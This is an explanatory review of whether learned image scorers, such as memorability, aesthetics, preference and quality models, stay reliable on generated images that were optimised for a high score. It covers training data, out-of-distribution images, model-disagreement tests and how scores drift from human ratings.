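# How far learned image scorers can be trusted on generated images that were optimised for a high score

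## Image scorers, image generators and the ways of optimising a score

A learned image scorer is a trained model that gives a picture a number to stand in for a human response, such as how well people remember the picture, how attractive they find it, or how closely they think it matches a prompt. Researchers use scorers because asking people is slow and expensive, and they now apply them to generated images as well as photographs. Often a search procedure selects the generated images solely to raise the score.

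In *GANalyze*, Goetschalckx, Andonian and colleagues (2019) optimised generated images for memorability. They used MemNet, a network that had learned, mostly from photographs, to predict how well people remember a picture, to steer the generator BigGAN towards "more memorable" dogs, snakes and cheeseburgers. For every 0.1 increase they aimed for, the score rose by about 0.07 on average. In many of the images, the object grew, moved towards the centre of the frame and became rounder or brighter, while clutter decreased. MemNet's training set contained no BigGAN images, because BigGAN did not yet exist, so its scores for these images needed separate evidence. Goetschalckx and colleagues provided it by testing people's memory of the images. Without such a test, trust in the scores has to rest on how the scorer was made.

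### How a scorer is made

Khosla, Raju and colleagues (2015) used a typical method to build MemNet in *Understanding and Predicting Image Memorability at a Large Scale*. They gathered 60,000 images from existing research collections of Flickr photographs, indoor and outdoor scenes, selfies, odd-looking objects, and some art and abstract pictures. Paid workers then played an online game in which they watched a stream of these pictures, each shown for 0.6 seconds, and pressed a key when they recognised an earlier one. An image's memorability is roughly the share of viewers who recognised its repeat. Repeats came after 35 to 150 other pictures, and since recognition falls with the logarithm of the delay, Khosla and colleagues corrected every score to a common delay. They collected about 80 responses per image.

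To fit MemNet, Khosla and colleagues started from a neural network that could already classify objects and scenes, and adjusted its weights to shrink the squared difference between its output and the measured memorability. They used 48,000 of the images for training, 2,000 for tuning and the remaining 10,000 for testing. On the test images, MemNet's ranking had a rank correlation of 0.64 with the human ranking, where 1 would be perfect agreement. This is close to the 0.68 they got when they split the human responses into two halves and compared them.

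That is a strong result, but the 10,000 test images were drawn at random from the same pool of 60,000 as the training images. It therefore supports trusting MemNet on other images from that pool, and gives no direct support for trusting it on images from any other source.

This restriction can matter even among photographs. In *Photo Aesthetics Ranking Network with Attributes and Content Adaptation*, Kong, Shen and colleagues (2016) trained a network to predict aesthetic ratings. Goetschalckx and colleagues later used this scorer under the name AestheticsNet. The training dataset, AADB, contains 10,000 Flickr photographs, each rated by five people, and excludes cartoons, paintings and advertisements. When trained on AADB, the network had a rank correlation with human ratings of 0.678 on 1,000 held-out photographs, but only 0.157 on AVA, a collection from a photography contest website. Kong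 and colleagues suggest that the scores differ because the contest voters have different tastes from the paid raters and because the contest photographs look different, many of them being professional or heavily edited. The experiment does not separate these two causes, so the drop cannot be attributed to the images alone.

### Rank correlation and calibration

A scorer can be good in two different senses, and five hypothetical images illustrate the difference. Suppose people rate images from 1 to 10, and a scorer predicts the average rating. Ranks run from lowest to highest.

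| Image | Average human rating | Score | Human rank | Score rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 6.0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 4 | 6.4 | 2 | 3 |
| C | 5 | 6.2 | 3 | 2 |
| D | 7 | 6.8 | 4 | 4 |
| E | 8 | 7.0 | 5 | 5 |

Rank correlation compares the last two columns and ignores everything else. Spearman's version takes the difference $d_i$ between the two ranks of each image and computes

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{N^3 - N}.$$

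Here only B and C have swapped places, so the squared differences add up to 2, and with $N = 5$ the result is $1 - 12/120 = 0.9$. Kendall's version counts pairs. Nine of the ten pairs are in the same order in both columns and one is not, which gives $(9 - 1)/10 = 0.8$, so the scorer looks excellent by either measure.

A scorer is calibrated if the images it gives a particular score receive that rating from people, on average. This scorer is poorly calibrated. It gives A a 6.0 where people give it a 2, and its scores span only one point where human ratings span six. Conversely, a scorer that outputs 5.2 for every image is perfectly calibrated on these five, because 5.2 is their average human rating, but it cannot order them.

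Kong and colleagues prefer rank correlation because it does not change when someone stretches or shifts the scores, so they do not have to match the output to the human scale. That is reasonable for sorting a photo album, but anyone who pushes a score upwards also needs to know how the human rating changes, which rank correlation does not measure. In the example, moving from C to B raises the score by 0.2 but lowers the human rating by a full point, while moving from B to D raises the score by 0.4 and the rating by three points.

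### The kinds of scorer and what they learned from

Memorability networks such as MemNet predict an image's recognition rate, and aesthetics networks such as AestheticsNet predict its rating. Similarly, no-reference quality models estimate an image's visual quality without comparing it with a clean original. Researchers now apply such models, including MANIQA and DeQA, to generated images.

CLIP is a network that maps images and texts into a shared vector space, where a picture and a fitting caption lie close together. CLIPScore is the cosine similarity between the prompt's vector and the image's vector. CLIP was trained on images paired with text, without human ratings.

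Preference models are trained on the choices of annotators, who pick or rank two or more images for the same prompt. The model learns to give the preferred image the higher score. HPS and PickScore are versions of CLIP fine-tuned on such choices, while ImageReward builds on BLIP, a similar network. The choices show which image people liked better but little about how much they liked either, so there is no rating scale for the scores to match. One can still check whether a larger gap in score goes with a larger majority preferring the higher-scoring image.

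Preference models are trained mostly on generated images. According to *Human Preference Score v2* (2023), the dataset behind the first HPS consists of Stable Diffusion images, and ImageReward's comes from DiffusionDB, a collection of images that users made with Stable Diffusion. PickScore's dataset is Pick-a-Pic. *Free Lunch Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models without Preference Image Pairs* (2025) lists its second version as human feedback on text-to-image generation. The HPS v2 dataset combines images from nine generators with real photographs from COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes, and contains 798,000 pairwise choices. *HPSv3* (2025) describes the photographs in that set as low in quality and adds 57,759 better ones. An automatic aesthetic predictor selected these by keeping the top tenth of each category, so HPSv3's training data depends partly on another scorer's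 output.

Detector-based judges check a prompt item by item. *GenEval* (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023) uses the object detector Mask2Former to look for the objects in the prompt, count them and compare their positions, then uses CLIP to classify their colours. It marks each image correct or incorrect. The detector was trained on COCO photographs, and Ghosh and colleagues did not assume that its accuracy on those would carry over to generated images. They collected human annotations on 1,200 images, two thirds of them generated, and found that GenEval agreed with the annotators 83% of the time, compared with 88% agreement among the annotators themselves.

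Vision-language judges, which are language models that accept images, are the most varied family. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways of getting a score from them. UnifiedReward writes out a score, while VQAScore uses the probability that the model assigns to a particular answer. DeQA also uses such a probability, so the families overlap. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) proposed replacing human labelling with a less direct method, in which the model LLaVA describes the image and a text-similarity measure compares the description with the prompt.

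Both versions of the LAION aesthetics predictor learned from human ratings of generated images. Black and colleagues, who also train a generator against this scorer, describe it as trained on 176,000 human image ratings but don't say what the images were. Schuhmann (2022), in *LAION-Aesthetics*, identifies the ratings as image-rating pairs from Simulacra Aesthetic Captions. Biderman, in *Simulacra Aesthetic Captions*, describes that dataset as synthetic images from early generators such as Stable Diffusion, which users rated from 1 to 10. Version 1 of the predictor learned only from 5,000 such pairs. For version 2, Schuhmann combined the 176,000 pairs with the roughly 250,000 AVA photographs and a set of logos.

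Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, audited version 2 and found that its training images were about 60% photographs, 34% generated images and 6% logos. The AVA photographs have about 210 ratings each on average, while the generated images have 1.2, and the 50 most active volunteers supplied 87.4% of the ratings of generated images. AVA voters judged each photograph against others on the theme of a contest, whereas the volunteers rated each generated image on its own. Schuhmann also chose the final model partly by eye, because he preferred the way the simple linear network sorted images, although other networks had slightly lower error.

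| Learned from | Scorer | Training images | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | MemNet | 60,000 images, mostly photographs, some art | Khosla and colleagues |
| Photographs | AestheticsNet | Flickr photographs (AADB) | Kong and colleagues |
| Photographs | GenEval's object detector | COCO photographs | Ghosh and colleagues |
| Generated images | LAION predictor, version 1 | 5,000 rated pairs from Simulacra Aesthetic Captions | Schuhmann |
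| Generated images | HPS, first version | Stable Diffusion images | *Human Preference Score v2* |
| Generated images | ImageReward | DiffusionDB images | *Human Preference Score v2* |
| Generated images | PickScore | Pick-a-Pic images | *Free Lunch Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models without Preference Image Pairs* |
| Both | LAION predictor, version 2 | AVA photographs, generated images, logos | Schuhmann; Taylor and colleagues |
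| Both | HPS v2 | Images from nine generators, COCO photographs | *Human Preference Score v2* |
| Both | HPSv3 | The HPS v2 images, newer generators' images, high-quality photographs | *HPSv3* |

### Generators and their latent spaces

An image generator turns random numbers into a picture. BigGAN takes a list of random numbers, $z$, and a class label such as "cheeseburger", and produces a picture of one. The set of all possible lists $z$ is the latent space. Each point in it corresponds to one picture per class, and neighbouring points usually give similar pictures, so a small step might enlarge the burger a little or darken the plate. Diffusion models, which include Stable Diffusion, start from an image of pure random noise and remove the noise over many small steps, guided by the prompt, until a picture remains.

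### Three ways of optimising a score

Best-of-N, the simplest optimiser, generates N images, scores them all and keeps the highest-scoring one. It does not change the generator, so the chosen image is always one that the generator could have produced on an ordinary run. Optimisation pressure also grows slowly with N. The best of N independent images falls, on average, at the $N/(N+1)$ quantile of the generator's score distribution, so it takes nine images to reach the 90th percentile and 99 to reach the 99th.

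Latent-space search stops waiting for luck. Both the scorer and the generator are differentiable, meaning that one can calculate how a small change in $z$ would change the score, and then move $z$ accordingly. Goetschalckx and colleagues used a mild form of this. They looked for a single direction $\theta$ that would serve for every starting picture, and replaced $z$ with $z + \alpha\theta$, where $\alpha$ works as a knob for how much more memorable the picture should become. To find $\theta$ they minimised

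$$\mathbb{E}\left[\big(A(G(z + \alpha\theta, y)) - (A(G(z, y)) + \alpha)\big)^2\right],$$

with $G$ for the generator, $A$ for the scorer and $y$ for the class label. In words, the score of the altered picture should equal the score of the original plus $\alpha$. They trained on 400,000 random starting points. A more aggressive search would work out a separate path for each picture. In both forms the generator's weights stay fixed, but the search can arrive at points that random sampling would practically never hit.

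Fine-tuning changes the generator itself. Black and colleagues' method, DDPO, uses reinforcement learning. It treats each denoising step as a decision and gives a reward only when the scorer rates the finished image. DDPO generates and scores a batch of images, adjusts the weights to make the steps that led to high scores more likely, and repeats the process with the updated generator. It needs only a number from the scorer, so the reward can be anything computable. One of the rewards they used was the file size of the compressed image. Reward-gradient methods such as ReFL and DRaFT also use the derivative of the score with respect to the generator's weights, so each update follows the direction in which the score rises.

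This order of strength is a rule of thumb, since best-of-N sampling with a very large N can optimise the score more strongly than a few cautious steps of fine-tuning. Unlike best-of-N sampling, fine-tuning is not limited to choosing from a fixed set of images. Images that the original generator almost never made can become the fine-tuned generator's normal output. In Hong and colleagues' experiments, these included high-scoring images with duplicated limbs and merged bodies.

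## What makes a generated image out of distribution for a scorer

An image is out of distribution for a scorer when images of its kind were absent from that scorer's training data or very rare in it. This varies between scorers and is separate from whether the image looks strange to people, as duplicated limbs and merged bodies do. A fantasy castle in the glossy style of Stable Diffusion has hardly any counterparts in AADB, the Flickr photographs used to train AestheticsNet, but probably has a great many in DiffusionDB, which was used to train ImageReward. The castle is therefore out of distribution for AestheticsNet but probably not for ImageReward.

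Whether an image is out of distribution for a scorer depends on how similar it must be to the training images, and no definition makes this fully precise. A useful definition counts an image as out of distribution if no training images share the features people judge images by, though people can disagree about which features those are. Requiring a pixel-for-pixel match would be less useful, because every new photograph would then be out of distribution.

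### Changed images, changed judgements and missing support

Let $p(x)$ be the probability of image $x$ in the training data, $q(x)$ its probability in use, and $P(y \mid x)$ the distribution of human responses $y$ to it. Under covariate shift, $q$ differs from $p$ while $P(y \mid x)$ stays the same, so the mix of images changes but people judge each image as before. This alone can raise a scorer's average error. Suppose a scorer misses the human rating by 0.05 on pictures of a single centred object and by 0.3 on crowded scenes. If single objects make up 95% of the training data and crowded scenes the rest, its average error there is 0.0625. If the two are equally common in use, its average error rises to 0.175.

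When $P(y \mid x)$ changes, the same picture gets different human ratings, for example because the raters or the question changed. Either this or covariate shift could explain AestheticsNet's drop in rank correlation from AADB to AVA. Asking AADB's paid raters to score the AVA photographs would help show which. If the network predicted their ratings well, the contest voters' taste would explain most of the drop; otherwise, the photographs would.

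Covariate shift is easiest to handle when every image scored in use had some chance of appearing in training. One can then refit the scorer with each training image weighted by $q(x)/p(x)$, its probability in use divided by its probability in training, so that images rarer in training than in use count for more. Where $p(x) = 0$, the ratio is undefined and there are no training images to weight. This problem is called missing support, where the support is the set of images with non-zero probability.

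In a finite collection, there is no sharp line between rare and missing kinds of image. If one photograph in 20,000 shows a particular kind of scene, MemNet's 48,000 training images would include two or three of them. An error of 0.3 on each would add only 0.0000045 to the scorer's average squared error, so training would do almost nothing to correct it. Collecting more photographs would add examples of the rare scenes, but not of pictures that a camera could not have taken.

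### Why photographs cannot show which scorer is right

For any scorer $f$ trained on photographs, we can define a second scorer $g(x) = f(x) + h(x)$, where $h$ is zero on photographs and can take any value on other images. Both have the same training error and the same rank correlation with human ratings on held-out photographs. Ratings of more photographs cannot distinguish them, and only a human judgement of an image on which $h$ is not zero can. Two real scorers would not agree exactly on photographs, but the argument still holds if their differences there are smaller than the noise in the human ratings.

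Nobody can collect judgements across the whole space of possible images, either. Wang and Simoncelli (2008) point out in *Maximum differentiation (MAD) competition* that even thousands of test images are spread extremely thinly over that space. Covering every combination of bright and dark pixels in a 16-by-16 picture would take $2^{256}$ images, or about $10^{77}$.

Where the training images leave gaps, a scorer's output depends on its inductive bias, meaning the assumptions, explicit or built in, by which it generalises from training images to new ones. *Controversial stimuli* (Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte, 2019) gives the example of a network that learns to tell pets from wild animals by traces the camera leaves in the image, because owners photograph pets with phones and professionals photograph wild animals with SLR cameras. The network could be very accurate on such photographs while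 relying on a feature that people never use.

*Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (Re Depaolini and Hasson, 2026) presents evidence that something similar happens with scorers. Re Depaolini and Hasson fitted small prediction layers on top of several existing vision networks to predict how authentic people find generated images. Several of these scorers reached about 80% of the accuracy that the noise in the ratings allows. Yet maps of the image regions that drove each prediction agreed only weakly between networks, and two of the networks predicted authenticity mainly from image quality, which correlates with it in that dataset. The experiment did not test the scorers on unfamiliar images, and such maps are imperfect. Still, scorers that rely on different regions could easily disagree on images where the contents of those regions no longer vary together.

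A scorer's inductive bias may still happen to resemble that of human vision, in which case the scorer will generalise well to generated images. The underdetermination argument is only that we cannot tell whether this is so from the scorer's record on photographs.

### Images made to split two models

If two models agree on ordinary images, we learn more by finding images on which they disagree and asking people about those. Wang and Simoncelli's maximum differentiation competition finds them by holding one model's output fixed while making the other's as high and as low as possible. If people easily see a difference between the two resulting images, the model with the fixed output is wrong, because it gave both the same value.

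The toy example compares two models of the contrast between a bright square and a darker background. One model measures the difference in luminance between them, and the other divides that difference by the luminance of the background. A square of 20 on a background of 10 and a square of 60 on a background of 50 both have a difference of 10, but their ratios are 1 and 0.2. If a viewer sees clearly more contrast in the first, the difference model is wrong. The competition then swaps the models' roles by keeping the ratio fixed and varying the difference.

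For photographs Wang and Simoncelli used gradients. Let $G_1$ and $G_2$ be the directions in image space in which the outputs of the two models rise fastest. To change the second output without changing the first, they removed from $G_2$ the part that lies along $G_1$:

$$G = G_2 - \frac{G_2^{T} G_1}{G_1^{T} G_1}\, G_1.$$

They took a small step along $G$ (or against it, to lower the second output), corrected the slight drift in the first output, and repeated.

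Wang and Simoncelli's main experiment compares two models that measure how badly a distorted image departs from its original. Mean squared error (MSE) averages the squared pixel differences, while the structural similarity index (SSIM) compares brightness, contrast and structure patch by patch. They made 200 image pairs from ten photographs at ten noise levels, and five people judged each pair twice. At low noise levels people could only guess which image of a pair was better. At middle and high levels they distinguished images with equal MSE much more reliably than images with equal SSIM, which favours SSIM. The experiment had only five judges, one of them an author, and neither model is a learned scorer, so it is better evidence for the method than for any claim about training data.

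The method can refute a model but cannot prove one correct, because a search that finds no visible difference may have got stuck. Wang and Simoncelli also concede that the images can be highly unnatural, so one might restrict the models to a narrower range of images. That is a fair defence of a scorer for holiday photographs, but it does not help someone who wants to score optimised images, which the restriction may exclude.

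Later versions of MAD competition select images from a large existing collection instead of synthesising them. *Group MAD Competition* compares 16 image-quality models on pairs selected from 94,880 distorted photographs, and *I Am Going MAD* (2020) searches unlabelled images for those on which classifiers disagree most.

Golan and colleagues went the other way and allowed the search to leave photographs behind altogether. They started from random noise and adjusted the pixels until classifier A detected class $a$ but not $b$, while classifier B detected $b$ but not $a$. With $p_A(a \mid x)$ for the probability that A gives to class $a$, they maximised

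$$\min\{\,p_A(a \mid x),\; 1 - p_A(b \mid x),\; p_B(b \mid x),\; 1 - p_B(a \mid x)\,\}.$$

The minimum is high only if all four quantities are high, so a high minimum means that the classifiers contradict each other and at least one must be wrong, whatever people see in the picture. If the classifiers agree, both may still be wrong about the image.

In their first experiment, Golan and colleagues compared nine classifiers of handwritten digits. Thirty people looked at 720 controversial images and 100 ordinary digits, and rated how likely each digit was to be present. When both classifiers in a pair had learned only to map images to labels, people typically saw no digit at all, so both classifiers were wrong. This held even for a classifier trained partly on non-digit images. Over the whole set, a generative classifier, which models what images of each digit look like, predicted people's responses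 best, but it did worse than the label-only classifiers on the ordinary digits alone.

A second experiment, with seven classifiers of small colour photographs and 60 people, produced a similar reversal. A conventional network first trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, did best on ordinary images, but a hybrid model that also learned the distribution of images did best overall. In both experiments, every model predicted people's responses less well than other people's responses did.

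These reversals are the most direct support for the underdetermination argument, because anyone who chose a model by its performance on ordinary images would have chosen the wrong one for the controversial images. However, the models classified tiny pictures, and the search made the controversial images specifically so that the models would disagree. The results therefore do not show how often two aesthetic scorers would disagree about a typical generated picture.

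### Unfamiliar to people, to the scorer, or to both

Some awkward cases help to test the definition. The last column below assumes a scorer or classifier trained only on photographs.

| Image | For people | For the scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Convincing generated portrait | Familiar | Familiar in content, though invisible traces of the generator may be new |
| Underwater photograph | Familiar to most | Unfamiliar if the training photographs include almost none |
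| Sharp, well-lit dog with five legs | Unfamiliar | Unfamiliar |
| Photograph with an invisible adversarial perturbation | Familiar | Familiar in content, unfamiliar in its fine pixel pattern |
| Meaningless pattern that a classifier labels with near certainty | Unfamiliar | Unfamiliar |
| Meaningless images with a near-maximal Inception Score | Unfamiliar | Unfamiliar |

The portrait is the easiest case. Re Depaolini and Hasson cite earlier work in which people did no better than chance at telling real faces from generated ones, at least for some categories of face, and photograph collections contain many faces. The table includes a reservation because, as in the camera example, a network may respond to traces that no person notices. Generated images with ordinary content can also differ visibly from photographs. *D-Judge* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) paired COCO photographs with images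 generated from the same photographs or their captions, and found larger gaps between the two in people's ratings than in automatic measures.

An underwater photograph is out of distribution for a scorer trained on photographs of streets and living rooms, even though it is real and most people have seen many like it.

The five-legged dog is a harder case, because the fur, the light and the lawn all resemble those in thousands of photographs, and only their combination with a fifth leg is new. By the definition above, the picture is out of distribution for the scorer, because people's judgement of it depends on the leg. But if the features the scorer uses do not reflect the number of legs, it will give the picture much the same score as one of a normal dog.

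People's ratings suggest that an image's naturalness depends more on whether its content makes sense than on its technical quality. In *Exploring the Naturalness of AI-Generated Images* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2023), 30 people rated 6,049 generated images for technical quality, whether the content made sense, and overall naturalness. The best linear formula for naturalness gave technical quality a weight of 0.145 and making sense a weight of 0.769. Yet technical quality alone had a rank correlation of 0.86 with naturalness, because most images in the set were good or bad in both respects. A scorer could therefore learn to reward sharpness and look accurate on these images, but it would overrate a sharp picture of something absurd.

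*Do Generative Priors Align with Human Naturalness Perception?* (Fukiage, 2026) reports a related failure. Fukiage turned the eyes and mouths upside down in photographs of faces, and rearranged shadows, reflections or objects in rendered scenes. Across pairs of original and altered images, the drop in people's naturalness ratings was almost unrelated to the change in five standard quality metrics that score an image without a reference, with typical correlations of 0.087 for faces and 0.009 for scenes. These metrics detect blur and noise, and the alterations added little of either. The result is evidence against using them to judge whether a picture makes sense, which they were not designed to do.

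An adversarial perturbation alters pixels by amounts too small to see, in a pattern computed to change a network's output. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, cite a case in which a network labelled a perturbed image of a lion as a library. Since the picture looks the same as before, the human judgement of the original still applies, and any change in the score is an error. Unfamiliar content has no original with a human judgement that can be reused. Golan and colleagues note that the same problem arises once a perturbation is large enough to see, because people may then agree with the network that the content has changed. The altered cheeseburgers in *GANalyze* look different from the originals, so the memorability of the originals cannot be used for the altered versions.

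Nguyen and colleagues used either an evolutionary algorithm or gradient ascent to search for images that a classifier would label with high confidence. Some of the resulting "fooling images" were unrecognisable to people, but the classifier labelled them with 99.99% confidence. One looked like white noise and was labelled "lion". A classifier's high confidence therefore does not show that an image resembles its training data. The high confidence might be partly because many classifiers have to divide their probability among the known classes and have no "none of these" option. That cannot be the full explanation, because Golan and colleagues let their classifiers reject every class and still found meaningless images that the classifiers accepted.

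The Inception Score has the same weakness. It rates a set of generated images by passing them through Inception, a classifier with 1,000 ImageNet classes:

$$\mathrm{IS} = \exp\Big(\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(y \mid x)\,\|\,p(y)\big)\big]\Big).$$

Here $p(y \mid x)$ is the classifier's distribution over labels for one image, $p(y)$ is the average of these distributions over the set, and KL measures how much the first differs from the second. The score is high when the classifier labels each image confidently and the labels are varied, and it cannot exceed 1,000. It does not depend on whether the images look like recognisable objects. A set with one fooling image per class would score about 998 if the classifier labelled each image with 99.99% confidence and spread the remainder evenly over the other classes.

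An image can therefore look real to people without being familiar to a scorer, or be familiar without looking real. The portrait is both realistic and familiar, and the fooling image is neither. The underwater photograph looks real but may be unfamiliar, while a picture with a duplicated hand looks wrong but may be familiar to a preference model trained on early Stable Diffusion output. A test of whether people find images realistic, such as the one in *GANalyze*, cannot by itself show that a scorer's training covered them.

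### Whether a generator's likelihood can measure familiarity

The likelihood a generator assigns to an image might measure how familiar that image is, because the generator learns which images are common. Diffusion models do not provide a likelihood directly, but their prediction error can be used instead. To compute it, one adds noise to the image, has the model predict the noise or the clean image, and averages the squared error over many noise levels and samples. In theory, common images should give small errors. Fukiage computed this error for 25 open image and video generators and compared it with people's naturalness ratings of the altered faces and scenes.

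For single images, the error was barely related to rated unnaturalness, with a median correlation that ranged from -0.20 to 0.24 depending on the set of images. Deleting one shadow from a rendered scene lowered the average error, even though a solid object in that light should cast a shadow. In a separate test with five of the generators, blurring a photograph lowered the error, but people rated the result as worse. The error seems to depend largely on how much fine detail an image contains.

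Subtracting the error of the original from the error of the altered version removes most of that influence. The differences correlated with the drop in people's ratings, with a median of 0.747 for faces and 0.334 for scenes, and the best generators reached 0.841 and 0.639. So the generators have learned something about how the parts of a face or a scene belong together. But the match was far from complete. People found even slightly wrong colours in reflections markedly unnatural, while the generators' errors rose only a little.

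This error does not measure how familiar an image is to a scorer. Computing it requires subtracting an original, which a newly generated picture usually lacks. The error also reflects the generator's training data, whereas familiarity depends on the scorer's. Stable Diffusion could well have a small error on a fantasy castle unlike anything in AADB. Fukiage also tested the error's agreement with perceived naturalness, so even a perfect correlation would only have shown that it measures how real an image looks.

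Fukiage cites earlier findings that likelihood-based models often assign higher likelihoods to out-of-distribution images than to their own training images. A generator trained on the scorer's own images could have this problem too, even though it would be trained on the right data.

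## How the relation between score and human judgement changes

Even if we know that an image is unfamiliar to a scorer, we do not know whether its score is wrong, or in what way. The scores could be too high by the same amount for every generated image, or they could be unrelated to human judgement. The usual test, a rank correlation with human ratings, detects the second problem but not the first. This section covers ordinary generated images, which nobody selected or altered to raise the score being tested.

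### Offset, slope and noise

The possible changes are easier to separate if we write the score as

$$s = a + b\,h + e,$$

where $h$ is the average human rating of the image and $e$ is an error that averages zero. The values of $a$ and $b$ and the spread of $e$ may all differ between photographs and generated images.

Suppose $a = 0$ and $b = 1$ for photographs, so a photograph that people rate 7 scores 7, ignoring the error. If generated images have the same slope but $a = 1$, their scores have a constant offset of 1, and a generated image that people rate 6.5 scores 7.5. Even if the scorer ranks the images within each group perfectly, it ranks this generated image above the photograph that people prefer.

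A test that mixes photographs and generated images can also miss the offset. For example, people might rate four photographs 5, 6, 7 and 8, and four generated images 4.5, 5.5, 6.5 and 7.5. With the same offset of 1, Spearman's correlation over all eight images is high, at 0.90, even though each generated image scores higher than the photograph that people rate half a point above it.

A changed slope means that $b$ differs. If it falls to 0.5 for generated images, an improvement that people value at one point raises the score by only half a point. Without noise this leaves the order intact. With noise, small differences in quality get lost, and the correlation drops. For a straight-line relation, Pearson's correlation (which measures how closely the points follow a line) is

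$$r = \frac{b\,\sigma_h}{\sqrt{b^2\sigma_h^2 + \sigma_e^2}},$$

where $\sigma_h$ is the spread of the human ratings and $\sigma_e$ the spread of the error. With $b = 1$, $\sigma_h = 1$ and $\sigma_e = 0.5$, it is 0.89. Halving the slope lowers it to 0.71, but so does doubling the noise, and so does halving the spread of the ratings. The last of these isn't a fault in the scorer at all, since it happens whenever the test images are more alike in quality. Rank correlation behaves in much the same way, so a lower figure on generated images does not by itself show which of the three has changed.

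The relation also need not be a straight line. Under saturation, the score stops rising once human ratings pass some level. For example, the scorer might give an 8 to every generated image that people rate 7 or higher. Under reversal, $b$ is negative, so the images people like more get lower scores.

| Change for generated images | Does rank correlation within generated images detect it? |
|---|---|
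| Constant offset | No |
| Lower slope | Only if there is noise, and then it looks the same as more noise |
| More noise | Yes |
| Saturation | Only if enough of the test images lie above the limit |
| Reversal | Yes, unless it affects only a small part of the range |

A scorer's offset from human judgement may also differ between generators. If it does, the differences look like noise in a correlation computed over all the images together, and they can make the scorer rank the generators in the wrong order.

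Published tests seldom allow an estimate of the offset between photographs and generated images, because the human ratings are on different scales. Wang, Duan and colleagues (2024) describe in *Quality Assessment for AI Generated Images with Instruction Tuning* how they built AIGCIQA2023, a set of 2,400 images from six generators. Twenty-eight students rated each image's quality from 0 to 5, and the researchers standardised each student's ratings and rescaled them so that an average rating became 50. This removes differences between strict and lenient raters, but it also means that a set of very poor images would average 50. A rating of 60 in this set therefore can't be compared with a 60 in a set of photographs. Papers that use such sets report Spearman's and Pearson's correlations, which an offset doesn't affect.

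The decomposition also needs a score for each image, which the Inception Score does not provide. Wang and colleagues point out that the Fréchet Inception Distance, another common measure of whole sets, does not provide one either.

### Quality models designed for photographs

*ELIQ* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared several quality models that learn without human ratings. Most such models were designed for photographs. NIQE, for example, measures how far an image's statistics depart from those of clean pictures, and QualiCLIP learned to match artificially damaged images with phrases about quality. The paper tested the models on two sets of photographs, KonIQ-10k and SPAQ, and three sets of generated images, AGIQA-3K, AIGCIQA2023 and AIGIQA-20K. AGIQA-3K contains about 3,000 images from six generators, and AIGCIQA2023 is slightly smaller and also covers six. AIGIQA-20K contains 20,000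 images from 15 generators. The figures below are Spearman correlations with human ratings.

| Scorer | KonIQ-10k (photographs) | SPAQ (photographs) | AGIQA-3K | AIGCIQA2023 | AIGIQA-20K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIQE | 0.551 | 0.703 | 0.523 | 0.511 | 0.208 |
| IL-NIQE | 0.453 | 0.719 | 0.609 | 0.594 | 0.335 |
| CLIP-IQA | 0.695 | 0.738 | 0.638 | 0.589 | 0.388 |
| MDFS | 0.733 | 0.741 | 0.672 | 0.659 | 0.691 |
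| QualiCLIP | 0.817 | 0.841 | 0.667 | 0.646 | 0.679 |
| GRepQ-Z | 0.768 | 0.823 | 0.613 | 0.602 | 0.624 |
| DUBMA | 0.703 | 0.834 | 0.684 | 0.671 | 0.695 |
| ELIQ | 0.818 | 0.842 | 0.801 | 0.767 | 0.786 |

Most of the models do worse on generated images, and the three at the top do very badly on AIGIQA-20K. But IL-NIQE does better on two of the generated sets than on KonIQ-10k, and DUBMA does about as well on AIGIQA-20K as on KonIQ-10k.

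Li and colleagues' own model, ELIQ, is a useful comparison because it learned from generated images. They made 1,200 good pictures with three recent generators, produced worse versions of them, and trained ELIQ to give the good ones higher scores. ELIQ and QualiCLIP are practically tied on photographs, with average correlations of 0.830 and 0.829, but on generated images ELIQ averages 0.785 and QualiCLIP 0.664. Testing the two scorers only on photographs would therefore have missed ELIQ's clear advantage on generated images.

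The training images may not explain the whole difference. ELIQ is built on Qwen3-VL-8B, a large vision-language model, and may owe some of its advantage to that. Li and colleagues also trained a version using only conventional damage such as noise, compression, poor composition and mismatched prompts. Its correlation was 0.796, and adding faults peculiar to image generators raised this only to 0.801. Even ELIQ does better on photographs than on the generated images it was made for, so part of the drop in the other rows probably comes from the test sets, which may be harder to rank.

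One likely reason for the rest is that generated images go wrong in different ways from photographs. According to Wang and colleagues, photographs usually suffer from noise, blur and compression, while generated images also have impossible structures and mismatched parts. One of their examples is a picture for the prompt "Three green peppers" that shows four peppers, one with a distorted stalk. A scorer that tracks only sharpness would miss the distorted stalk, so differences in human ratings that depend on it would look like extra random variation. A scorer that sees only the image also can't detect that there is one pepper too many, because the correct number is given in the prompt.

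### Quality models trained on early generators

One remedy is to train the scorer on rated generated images, which works well as long as the images to be scored resemble the training images. To test scorers on images that do not, Chen, Lin and Mai (2026), in *Bridging Adversarial and Collaborative Learning for AI-Generated Image Quality Assessment*, trained seven scorers on AGIQA-3K or AIGCIQA2023 and applied them to EvalMi-50K. This dataset contains 50,400 images from 24 newer generators, including DALL-E 3, Flux and Stable Diffusion 3.5. The table gives Spearman correlations with human ratings of visual quality.

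| Scorer | Trained and tested on AGIQA-3K | Trained on AGIQA-3K, tested on EvalMi-50K | Trained and tested on EvalMi-50K |
|---|---|---|---|
| MANIQA | 0.877 | 0.062 | not reported |
| Re-IQA | 0.842 | 0.179 | not reported |
| TReS | 0.830 | -0.068 | 0.394 |
| MA-AGIQA | 0.887 | 0.291 | not reported |
| LIQE | 0.874 | 0.182 | 0.811 |
| IPCE | 0.884 | 0.506 | not reported |
| ACL-IQA | 0.897 | 0.606 | 0.881 |

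The LIQE row is the most informative. When LIQE trains on images from the six early generators, it barely predicts the ratings of images from the 24 newer ones. Neither the network nor the new ratings can fully explain this, because LIQE can learn to predict the ratings in either set when it trains on images from that set. The high correlation in the last column also rules out the possibility that the newer images are too similar in quality to rank.

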